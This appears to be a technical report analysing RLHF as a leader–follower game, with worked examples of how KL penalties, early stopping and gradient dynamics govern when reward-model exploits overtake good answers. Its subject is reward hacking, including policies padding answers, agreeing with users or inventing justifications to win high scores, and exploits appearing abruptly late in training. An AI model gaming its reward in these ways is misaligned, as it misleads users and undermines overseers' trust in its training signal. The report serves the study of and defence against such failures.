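# Reward models and policies that do not fully best-respond: KL penalties, limited training and best-of-n as soft responses

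## The reward model, the policy and the assumption of full best response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise but cannot easily state as a rule, such as tact or clarity. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is one part of today's post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a large body of text.

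The method has a well-known weakness. A second model, trained on people's judgements, scores the language model's answers, and it scores some bad answers too highly. How far training pushes the language model towards those answers depends on how completely it optimises the score. Game-theoretic analyses often assume that it optimises the score fully.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

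The standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a text-predicting model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. The resulting model is the *reference policy*, π_ref. A *policy* is a language model seen as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

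Next, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons, which covered 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, developers fit a *reward model*, a function r that gives any answer a single number. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a predicted chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

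Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, and adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

In the last step the policy produces answers to prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. As Lambert points out, the whole answer counts as one action and has no effect on which prompt comes next. One can therefore study the problem a prompt at a time, as a single choice among answers, and the formulas below leave the prompt out. The algorithm usually maximises

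E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The *KL divergence* in the second term measures, in units called nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

The score r is a proxy for the *true value* v, which is how good an answer is by the standard the reward model is meant to capture. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two the proxy gap. They argue that strong optimisation moves a policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Policies take advantage of the gap, for example, by padding answers, agreeing with whatever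 the user believes or inventing justifications. An *exploit* is an answer with a high score and a low true value.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose that a prompt admits three kinds of answer. The numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of answer | Reference probability | Score r | True value v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

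The scores match the true values for ordinary and good answers, but the exploit's score is three points too high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that a person would prefer the exploit to a good answer 73% of the time. Fitting can easily leave this error uncorrected, because only one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers is an exploit, and people comparing those answers will seldom see one.

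Ordinary answers add nothing to either average, so a policy's average true value is π(good) − π(exploit) and its average score is π(good) + 2π(exploit). For the reference policy, these are 0.098 and 0.101. The highest possible average true value is 1, which a policy reaches by always giving good answers.

### The designer leads and the policy follows

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and then responds. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats RLHF as such a game, in which whoever selects the reward model and the penalty coefficient leads and the policy optimiser follows. On this reading, reward hacking (training that raises the score at the expense of true value) is no more mysterious than a contractor profiting from a badly drafted contract. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026),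 in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use the same order. They add that the leader can replace the reward model she learned from users with any scores within a bound, anticipating how the policy will respond. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that economists call these two roles principal and agent.

With a single round of RLHF and a frozen reward model, the designer moves first. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reverses this order and makes the policy the leader, because in repeated rounds developers retrain the reward model on the policy's answers.

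A follower *fully best-responds* when it puts all its probability on the answers with the highest score. In the example, only the exploit has the highest score, 2, so a follower that fully best-responds gives the exploit every time. Its average score is then 2 and its true value is −1.

The meaning of "best response" depends on the objective. Garrido-Merchán applies the phrase to the policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty, as do Wang and colleagues. That policy generally spreads its probability over many answers. In this report, this is a *soft response*, meaning one that favours higher-scored answers without putting all the probability on the top-scored one. Strictly speaking, every language model responds softly, because its output layer normally gives every possible answer a probability above zero, as Gauthier and colleagues note. Training can therefore bring a model close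 to full best response but never all the way.

Most of the table does not affect the prediction of −1, because a full best responder always gives the top-ranked answer. It would give the exploit every time even if the exploit had a reference probability of one in a billion or led the good answer by only 0.01 points.

### Ties, and why theorists like the assumption

Two answers may tie for the top. Suppose the designer lowered the exploit's score from 2 to 1, level with a good answer. A full best responder could then give good answers, exploits or any mixture of them, and its true value could lie anywhere from 1 down to −1. A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* resolves such ties in the leader's favour. It is a reward model together with a policy that attains

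max over r of [ max over π in BR(r) of E_π[v(y)] ]

where r ranges over the reward models open to the designer and BR(r) is the set of policies that fully best-respond to r. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium the inner maximum becomes a minimum, and ties go against the leader.

The favourable rule seems optimistic, but the usual defence, given in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020), is that the leader can break the tie herself while giving up almost nothing. Scoring the exploit 0.999 would make the good answer strictly best, though the designer must know which answers are exploits, and that is the hard part in RLHF. The rule also ensures that a best commitment exists. In a two-action game that Garrido-Merchán works through, the leader earns 2 if both players move at once and 3.5 if she commits to an even mixture of her actions. That mixture makes the follower exactly indifferent, so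 without the favourable rule the leader could get as close to 3.5 as she liked, but no mixture would be best.

Theorists also have practical reasons for the assumption. It predicts behaviour from payoffs alone, so nobody has to estimate how careful or how well trained the follower is. It also makes finite games easier to compute. The leader takes each possible response in turn, solves a linear programme for the best commitment that makes that response optimal, and keeps the best result. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, use this method as the baseline in their study of cyber defence. A theorem by von Stengel and Zamir, restated by Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) in *Pure or Unstable*, also shows that for almost all payoffs the leader can do as well, or as nearly as well as she likes, when the follower breaks ties against her as when he breaks them in her favour.

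That theorem concerns the leader's payoff, and her actual commitment can still be fragile. Bulinski and colleagues prove that, for almost all leader payoffs, an optimal commitment that involves randomising is unstable, meaning that the follower has another reply that is equally good for itself but worse for the leader. A tiny adjustment also works only on a follower that reacts to tiny differences. In one of Rahman and colleagues' network games, the strong Stackelberg commitment was worth −63.1 to the defender in theory but about −80 against simulated attackers that split ties. A softly responding policy poses the same difficulty, since it will treat scores of 0.999 and 1 as practically equal.

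One technical advantage of a soft response is that it can remove the need for a tie-breaking rule. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a problem in which the follower may have many optimal policies, and adds a bonus for randomness so that only one policy is optimal.

### Two meanings of exploitability

Two different quantities go by the name *exploitability*, and they can move in opposite directions.

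In game theory the word refers to what players could still gain by switching to a best response. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning in games, takes each player's possible gain and averages over the players. With the reward model fixed, only the policy's own gain is of interest:

score gap = max r(y) − E_π[r(y)]

For the reference policy, the gap is 2 − 0.101 = 1.899. An exact best response is often infeasible to compute in large games, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trains an approximate one by reinforcement learning. The trained response can do worse than the exact one, which makes the measured gap too small. RLHF is similar in that the trained policy is an approximate best response to the reward model's scores.

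Exploitation can also mean the true value lost to exploits. A policy's *exploitation loss* is each exploit's probability times its shortfall from a good answer, summed over all exploits. In the example the shortfall is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the loss is 2π(exploit), or 0.002 for the reference policy. The *worst-case exploitation loss* is the loss if the policy fully best-responded to the same reward model. In the example it is 2.

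| Policy | Average score | Average true value | Score gap | Exploitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reference policy | 0.101 | 0.098 | 1.899 | 0.002 |
| Always good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full best response | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The policy with no score gap does the most damage, and a developer who watched only the gap would mistake it for a success. However, exploitation loss is only part of the total shortfall. The reference policy falls 0.902 short of the highest possible true value, and 0.900 of this comes from its ordinary answers.

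Experimenters can measure something close to exploitation loss when they have a trusted standard to check against. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a language model acts as judge and supplies the only reward. Every ten training steps, the policy answers each of 100 evaluation problems twice. The exploitation rate for a family of loopholes is the share of those 200 answers that belong to the family and are wrong by the trusted standard, but that the judge accepts. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this rate is the exploitation loss from that family. The experimenters count only a rise from step 0, so that the judge's initial errors are not attributed to training. The reference policy's loss of 0.002 is one such initial error.

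Hackability is a separate, yes-or-no property. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which two reward functions are hackable if some policy beats another on the first function but loses to it on the second. The example qualifies because full best response beats "always good" on score but loses to it on true value. The definition does not address how likely training is to produce the worse policy.

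Full best response is also not always the worst case, because a full best responder maximises the score, not the harm. If the exploit scored 0.9, a full best responder would give only good answers and the loss would be zero, while the reference policy would still give one exploit in a thousand. Rahman and colleagues found a comparable pattern in another of their games, where a defender who planned optimally for each attacker did better against a perfect best responder (−48.94) than against a rather error-prone one (−51.19). When the exploit scores 2, as in the table, the loss of 2 is the largest possible, because a full best responder gives the exploit every time.

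### What holds a real policy back

Three limits keep policies from responding fully. A KL penalty penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and always giving the exploit, which has probability 0.001 under the reference policy, would mean a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats. A limited number of training steps ends the optimisation before it is complete. In *best-of-n* sampling, developers draw n answers from the reference policy without changing it and return the highest-scoring one, so an exploit can appear only if it is among the n draws. Developers may combine these limits or drop some of them. The runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* had no KL penalty and stopped after 300 steps.

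*Response strength* is how close the outcome comes to full best response. It rises with a smaller β, more training steps or a larger n. In the example, the average true value is negative only when exploits outnumber good answers, and the reference policy starts with 99 good answers for every exploit. Under full best response, the policy would produce only exploits, and the average would be −1. The question is how close the average comes to −1 under a KL penalty, limited training or a choice among n samples.

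## How a KL penalty softens the policy's response

Under a KL penalty, a policy that gives the exploit earns the exploit's score of 2 but loses β points for every nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that maximizes average score minus this penalty has an exact formula, which shows how often it gives the exploit at any value of β.

### The policy that maximises the penalised objective

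The derivation, which Lambert gives at length, starts by combining the two terms. Both are averages over the policy's own answers, so the objective is a single average:

E_π[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution, π*, by weighting each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z, the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference policy cancels and what remains is

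β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a tilt of the reference policy towards high-scoring answers. The tilt is easiest to see in the odds between two answers:

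π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is also the predicted odds that a person prefers a to b, so at β = 1 the policy multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds. In the example, the predicted odds favour the exploit by 2.7 to 1, so the number of good answers per exploit falls from 99 to 36. At β = 1/3 the factor is 2.7 cubed, or about 20, and the number falls to five.

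### A quantal response with a prior

Economists use a closely related formula. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, studied players who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. In the logit version of their model, a player chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the option's expected payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

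Setting u = r and λ = 1/β reproduces π* if the reference policy gives every answer the same probability. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) likewise notes that a model penalizing KL divergence from a prior reduces to the usual logit function in the special case of a uniform prior. A language model's reference policy is very far from uniform, so RLHF needs the general case. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes it for any decision-maker who begins with prior choice probabilities and reweights them by exp(αU), where U is the utility. The coefficient α converts between utility and information, as 1/β does here.

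The policy π* is also an ordinary logit response to the adjusted score r(y) + β ln π_ref(y), in which the second term penalizes answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

McKelvey and Palfrey needed an equilibrium because each player's payoffs depend on how the others choose. With a frozen reward model, only the policy responds, and the formula gives its response directly. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), two policies compete to produce the preferred answer. With a KL penalty on each policy, this game has a unique quantal response equilibrium, where an answer's log-probability is its reference log-probability plus a payoff term divided by β, up to a constant. The payoff term depends on the opponent's policy, so one has to solve for both policies together.

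The formula also determines how the policy breaks ties. As β approaches zero, π* puts all its probability on the top-scored answers, in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the designer lowers the exploit's score to 1, the same as a good answer's, the policy approaches 99 good answers for every exploit, and its true value approaches 0.98. This is close to the value of 1 in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but only because the exploit is rare in the reference policy. If the exploit were as common there as good answers, the true value would approach 0.

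### A changed goal differs from imperfect optimisation

McKelvey and Palfrey model the softness of a response as error. The policy π* makes no error, because it is an exact best response to the penalised objective, but it is suboptimal when measured by r alone. The table compares four policies at β = 1/3.

| Policy | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.101 | 0 | 0.101 |
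| Always good | 1 | 2.31 | 0.229 |
| Always exploit | 2 | 6.91 | −0.303 |
| π* | 0.849 | 1.36 | 0.397 |

Always giving the exploit is the full best response to the score, but it does worse on the penalised objective than no training.

The derivation above shows that any policy π falls short of the best penalised objective by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), which measures how imperfectly the policy has been optimised. A developer who wants a higher score needs to know whether imperfect optimisation or the penalty is limiting it. If training at β = 1/3 has stalled at an average score of 0.5, the policy has not reached π*, and more steps or a better algorithm could help. Once the policy reaches π*, where the average score is 0.85, only a smaller β will raise the score further. In practice, training only approaches π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common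 algorithm for this stage, as an approximate optimiser of the penalised objective.

The penalty also serves a different purpose in RLHF than in theories of bounded rationality. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) use the penalty to represent the resources needed to compute a better choice, and recover ordinary utility maximisation when computation takes no resources. In RLHF, the developer adds the penalty because she distrusts the reward model's scores for answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

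A policy's behaviour alone does not show whether its softness comes from a penalty or from incomplete training. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that any policy π exactly maximises the penalised objective for the reward β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This fact comes from direct preference optimisation, which inverts the formula for π* to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Even a half-trained policy is therefore an exact response to some reward, so the claim that a policy responds exactly is meaningful only once r and β are fixed.

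### The scale of the scores sets the response strength

The score and the coefficient appear in π* only as the ratio r/β, so multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, as Yamashita and colleagues also note, because Z absorbs it.

Suppose β is 0.5 and a second reward model ranks all answers as the first does but doubles every score. The share of exploits rises from 3% to 32%, and the average true value falls from 0.40 to 0.26. The two reward models would do equally well on a test of how often they pick the answer people prefer. They differ only in confidence, since doubling the gap between two scores makes the predicted preference more lopsided. An overconfident reward model therefore produces a stronger response from the policy even if it makes no additional ranking errors. A designer who anticipates the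 policy's response can also choose the scale of the scores.

Some training algorithms remove this effect of scale. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every score then leaves the training signal unchanged. However, the division makes the response strength vary from prompt to prompt, because dividing by a small standard deviation acts like shrinking β. In the example, the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so with large groups a nominal β of 1 would at first act like a β of about 0.30. This effective β would change as training altered the spread of the scores.

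### When the exploit overtakes the good answer

Under full best response any lead in score is enough, but under a KL penalty the lead has to outweigh the exploit's rarity. From the formula for the odds, the exploit becomes likelier than a good answer when

r(exploit) − r(good) > β ln(π_ref(good)/π_ref(exploit))

In the example, the exploit's reward lead is 1 and the reference policy's odds against it are 99 to 1, so the exploit becomes the more likely response when 1/β exceeds ln 99, or about 4.6.

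| 1/β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average score | Average true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.18 |
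| Full best response | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 6.91 |

The average score rises steadily down the table, while the true value rises and then falls. Each increase of 1 in 1/β multiplies the weight of good answers by 2.7 and the weight of exploits by 7.4, but exploits start with so little weight that good answers gain more probability at first. The true value peaks at about 0.485, when 1/β is close to 2.9, and falls to zero at the takeover threshold, where exploits and good answers are equally common.

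At 1/β = 3, the true value is 0.52 below its maximum of 1, with 0.27 of the loss coming from ordinary answers and 0.25 from exploits. Strengthening the response to 1/β = 4 reduces the loss from ordinary answers to 0.10 but increases the loss from exploits to 0.64.

Rarity gives less protection than one might expect, because the threshold grows only with its logarithm. If the exploit were ten times rarer in the reference policy, the threshold would rise from 4.6 to 6.9. Halving its lead over the good answer, from 1 point to 0.5, would raise the threshold to 9.2. Even an exploit with a reference probability of one in a billion would take over at about 18, whereas one with a lead of only 0.01 points would not take over until 1/β reached 460. Large scoring errors are therefore the main danger, and rarity protects even less if the errors are heavy-tailed, with a few that are enormous.

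### How far the score can fall short

A simple comparison shows how close a KL-penalised policy must come to full best response on the score. Let y* be the top-scored answer. A policy that always gives y* has a KL divergence of ln(1/π_ref(y*)) and a penalised objective of r(y*) − β ln(1/π_ref(y*)). Since π* maximises that objective, it does at least as well, and its average score is no lower than its penalised objective. Hence

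r(y*) − E_π*[r(y)] ≤ β ln(1/π_ref(y*))

In the example, the right-hand side is 6.9β. At 1/β = 5, the bound is 1.38 and the actual shortfall is 0.44. At 1/β = 10, the bound is 0.69 and the shortfall is only 0.004. The bound is loose, but we can compute it without knowing the other scores. It does not guarantee high true value, because when the top-scored answer is an exploit, a small shortfall in score means that the policy is close to the worst outcome.

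Real language models give any single long answer a tiny probability, so the bound is more useful for a group of answers. If every answer in a group scores at least s, and the reference policy produces some answer from the group with probability p, then by the same argument π* has an average score of at least s − β ln(1/p). For example, if the reference policy solves a maths problem once in a hundred attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then at β = 0.001 π* would solve it at least 99.5% of the time.

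### Coefficients in current use

Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At that value, leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, a one-point lead in score would outweigh reference odds of up to e^1000 to 1 against the higher-scoring response. If training reached π*, the result would be almost indistinguishable from full best response, so any remaining softness would have to come mainly from incomplete optimisation.

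Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, omits it, and Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among the other projects that do. He explains that reasoning runs have become longer and developers want the policy to explore further from its starting point. He adds that their reward functions, which often check answers automatically, are less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model. He cautions that published reports may leave out some techniques, so this kind of list is incomplete.

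The second reason does not apply to RLHF, where the reward is a learned model of people's judgements. Lambert writes that a KL penalty was still the most popular way to restrain the policy in RLHF in 2026. The reference policy can be the fine-tuned model or an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers and monitor it throughout training, because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. According to Lambert, algorithms such as PPO, which change the model's parameters, typically move the policy much further from the reference than best-of-n sampling does.

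KL coefficients from different projects are hard to compare. The same β, such as 0.001, may correspond to quite different response strengths depending on the scale of the scores, any normalisation, and where developers apply the penalty. Early RLHF systems subtracted the penalty from the reward. Huang and colleagues explain that reasoning systems often put it in the training loss instead, to avoid penalising long answers.

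### An experiment in which the penalty failed

Huang and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could keep a training run from deteriorating. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using DAPO. The share of correct answers in training kept rising, but accuracy on AIME24, their validation set of competition problems, rose and then fell. They went back to the checkpoint just before the fall, made it the reference policy and resumed training with different values of β. They measured accuracy by sampling 32 answers to each problem.

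Without a KL penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. Penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped any improvement. The pattern was the same with two estimators of the KL divergence. Results were worse with the original base model as the reference policy, and performance deteriorated rapidly.

Huang and colleagues base their explanation on the direction of the divergence. The penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is an average over the policy's own answers. It penalizes the policy for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, but only slightly for dropping answers that the reference policy often gives. Suppose a policy drops answers that make up half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Its reverse divergence is only ln 2,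 or 0.69 nats, which at β = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.07 points. Its forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is infinite. After 100 steps of resumed training, they found that larger coefficients had sharply reduced the reverse divergence but had reduced the forward one far less. They conclude that the policy had collapsed onto a narrow set of shortcuts that did not work on new problems.

Under the closed form π*, equally scored answers keep their reference proportions, so an exact maximiser would not abandon any method that leads to a correct answer. The collapse must therefore come from training that falls short of π*, or from how training generalises to new problems. The penalty does little to correct such a collapse, because dropping half of the correct answers would lower the penalised objective by at most 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001.

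This experiment shows that a small reverse KL divergence does not guarantee that a policy has kept the reference policy's useful behaviour. It is only indirect evidence about exploits, because the reward checked the final answer by the same standard in training and validation. Huang and colleagues distinguish the failure from reward hacking.

Their remedy, ARMOR, replaces the penalty with a correct answer from the reference policy in each group of training answers, and optimises a mixture of that policy and the one being trained. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% at the best DAPO checkpoint to 45.8% with ARMOR, and from 45.6% to 54.3% for a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which biases the results on that benchmark upward, but accuracy also rose on the other two.

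ARMOR worked better still when the researchers periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. With a KL penalty and a learned reward model, the same practice would risk strengthening the policy's response at each stage. If each stage of training reaches its own maximiser, k stages with the same β produce a policy proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β), so the response is k times as strong as after one stage. In the example, five stages at β = 1 give the same policy as one stage at β = 0.2, with a true value of −0.19. The final policy is 4.2 nats from the original reference, although no stage moves it more than 0.2 nats from that stage's reference.

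## How a limited number of training steps softens the response

Stopping training early also produces a soft response, even without a KL penalty, because the policy has not yet settled on the top-scored answers and still gives the others some probability. In one idealised form of training, stopping early and adding a KL penalty give exactly the same policy. Ordinary training differs from this idealised form mainly in how it treats rare answers, which matters because exploits are often rare.

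### Early stopping as a KL penalty

The idealised method is *mirror descent*. Each step moves to the policy that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t)

where π_t is the current policy and η is the step size. This is the familiar penalised objective with the current policy as the reference and 1/η as the coefficient, so it has the same kind of solution. Each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηr(y)) and rescales. After k steps from the reference policy,

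π_k(y) = π_ref(y) exp(kη r(y)) / Z

This is the same policy, π*, that full training under a KL penalty would produce with β = 1/(kη), so doubling the number of steps k has the same effect as halving β.

With η = 0.1, ten steps in the example correspond to β = 1 and thirty steps to β = 1/3. The true value peaks after about 29 steps, and exploits overtake good answers after 46 steps.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this path as its benchmark. It shows that, for a single prompt, the average score after k steps is within ln(1/p)/(kη) of the maximum, where p is the probability of the top-scored answers under the reference policy. This is the earlier bound for a KL penalty, with 1/(kη) in place of β.

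### A penalty and a step limit together

Many runs have both a KL penalty and too few steps to reach its maximiser. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, give an update that covers this case. They designed it for games between two learning players, but it also works for one policy and a frozen reward model. Each step maximises the average score minus two penalties, β KL(π ‖ π_ref) for leaving the reference policy and (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t) for leaving the current one. The solution is

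π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [π_t(y) · π_ref(y)^(βη) · exp(ηr(y))]^(1/(1+βη))

where ∝ means "proportional to". If training starts at π_ref, every later policy has the form π_ref(y) exp(s_t r(y)) / Z, where s_t is the response strength after t steps. Putting this form into the update gives

s_{t+1} = (s_t + η) / (1 + βη), with s_0 = 0

The strength settles at 1/β, and each step divides the remaining distance to 1/β by 1 + βη. Therefore

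s_t = (1/β) [1 − (1 + βη)^(−t)]

An undertrained policy behaves like a fully trained one with a KL coefficient of 1/s_t, which is larger than β. The exact factor depends on the update. With the update in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), it would be (1 − βη)^t instead of (1 + βη)^(−t), which makes little difference when βη is small.

The table applies the formula to the example, with β = 0.2 and η = 0.1.

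| Steps | Strength without a penalty | Strength with β = 0.2 | Exploits with β = 0.2 | True value with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.21 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.14 | 14% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.31 | 40% | 0.13 |
| 200 | 20 | 4.90 | 56% | −0.15 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 59% | −0.19 |

A developer who judged this penalty at step 50 would think it well chosen, because the true value is close to its peak. It is that high only because training is unfinished. Exploits overtake good answers later, at step 127.

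Early in a run the strength is close to tη, and the penalty has little effect. The strength later levels off near 1/β, and further steps add little. The changeover comes at around 1/(βη) steps, which is 50 here. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, it would come at 10,000 steps of the same size, so after 1,000 steps the strength would be 95 with the penalty and 100 without it.

### Ordinary gradient steps move rare answers slowly

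Developers do not train language models by exact mirror descent. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO with a KL penalty approximates both mirror descent and the *natural policy gradient*, which corrects each step for its effect on the policy's probabilities. But an exact natural gradient step requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per model parameter, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls impractical for large language models.

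An ordinary policy gradient step omits the correction. Consider a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. A gradient step of size η changes the logit of answer y by

η π(y) (r(y) − E_π[r])

A policy gradient step changes the logit of answer y by ηπ(y)(r(y) − E_π[r]). The factor π(y), which natural policy gradient and mirror descent omit, slows the growth of rare answers. In the example, the exploit scores 1.90 above the reference policy's average and a good answer scores 0.90 above it. Yet the first gradient step raises the logit of good answers 47 times as much as that of exploits, because good answers are 99 times as common.

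With η = 0.1, exploits overtake good answers after 46 steps of mirror descent but only after about 140,000 exact gradient steps. In the gradient run, the exploit's share first falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12,000, because good answers gain probability faster. From about step 650 until shortly before exploits overtake them, good answers make up more than 99% of the total. When the average score reaches 0.85, the policy gives exploits 0.1% of the time, compared with 12% for the KL-penalised policy with the same average score.

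An exploit takes over abruptly because its growth rate rises with its probability, which climbs from 1% to 50% in about 540 steps. A developer who had watched 100,000 steps of excellent behaviour would have little warning.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that such delays can be extreme. In what they call *coverage collapse*, the top-scored answers become much rarer while the average score keeps rising. In the problem they construct, the initial policy gives a top-scored answer at least one time in six. Ordinary policy gradient still drives that probability down to an exponentially small value, and it needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best score. The result holds with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength. The proof covers only this constructed problem, though they expect the same collapse in more complex settings.

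They regard the collapse as a failure because they want the policy to learn the top-scored answer. When that answer is an exploit, the same delay protects the user. This protection depends on good answers being more common than exploits at the start, because otherwise ordinary gradient steps would amplify the exploits first. The tabular calculation also ignores that real language models share parameters across answers, so training on one answer can change the probability of others.

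### The spread of scores sets the pace

The strength of the response depends on the reward model as well as the number of steps, because some reward models train a policy faster than others. Razin and colleagues trace the difference to *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's answers to a prompt. In mirror descent with small steps, the average score rises at a rate equal to this variance. In the example the variance is 0.093 and the exploit contributes only 4% of it, so the pace of early training gives almost no information about exploits.

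The first theorem covers ordinary policy gradient with very small steps and exact gradients. It shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer. The bound applies to raising the true value as well as the score.

Their second theorem, for tabular policies, shows that a more accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks more pairs of answers correctly, can improve the policy more slowly. For any initial policy, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true value arbitrarily slowly, because it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely answers. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the true value quickly, because it scores one good answer far above everything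 else. The training time this takes is at most proportional to 1 over that answer's initial probability. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is faster can depend on the initial policy.

To test this, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B and treated the scores from ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the true values. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores while keeping their order, and also trained Pythia directly on the true scores. All the reward models used a common scale, and each training run lasted six passes through the prompts.

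| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on the public dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true scores | 0.111 | 100% |

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training score and 0.83 with the rise in true value. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in true value. The compressed scores raised the true value far more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than the true scores.

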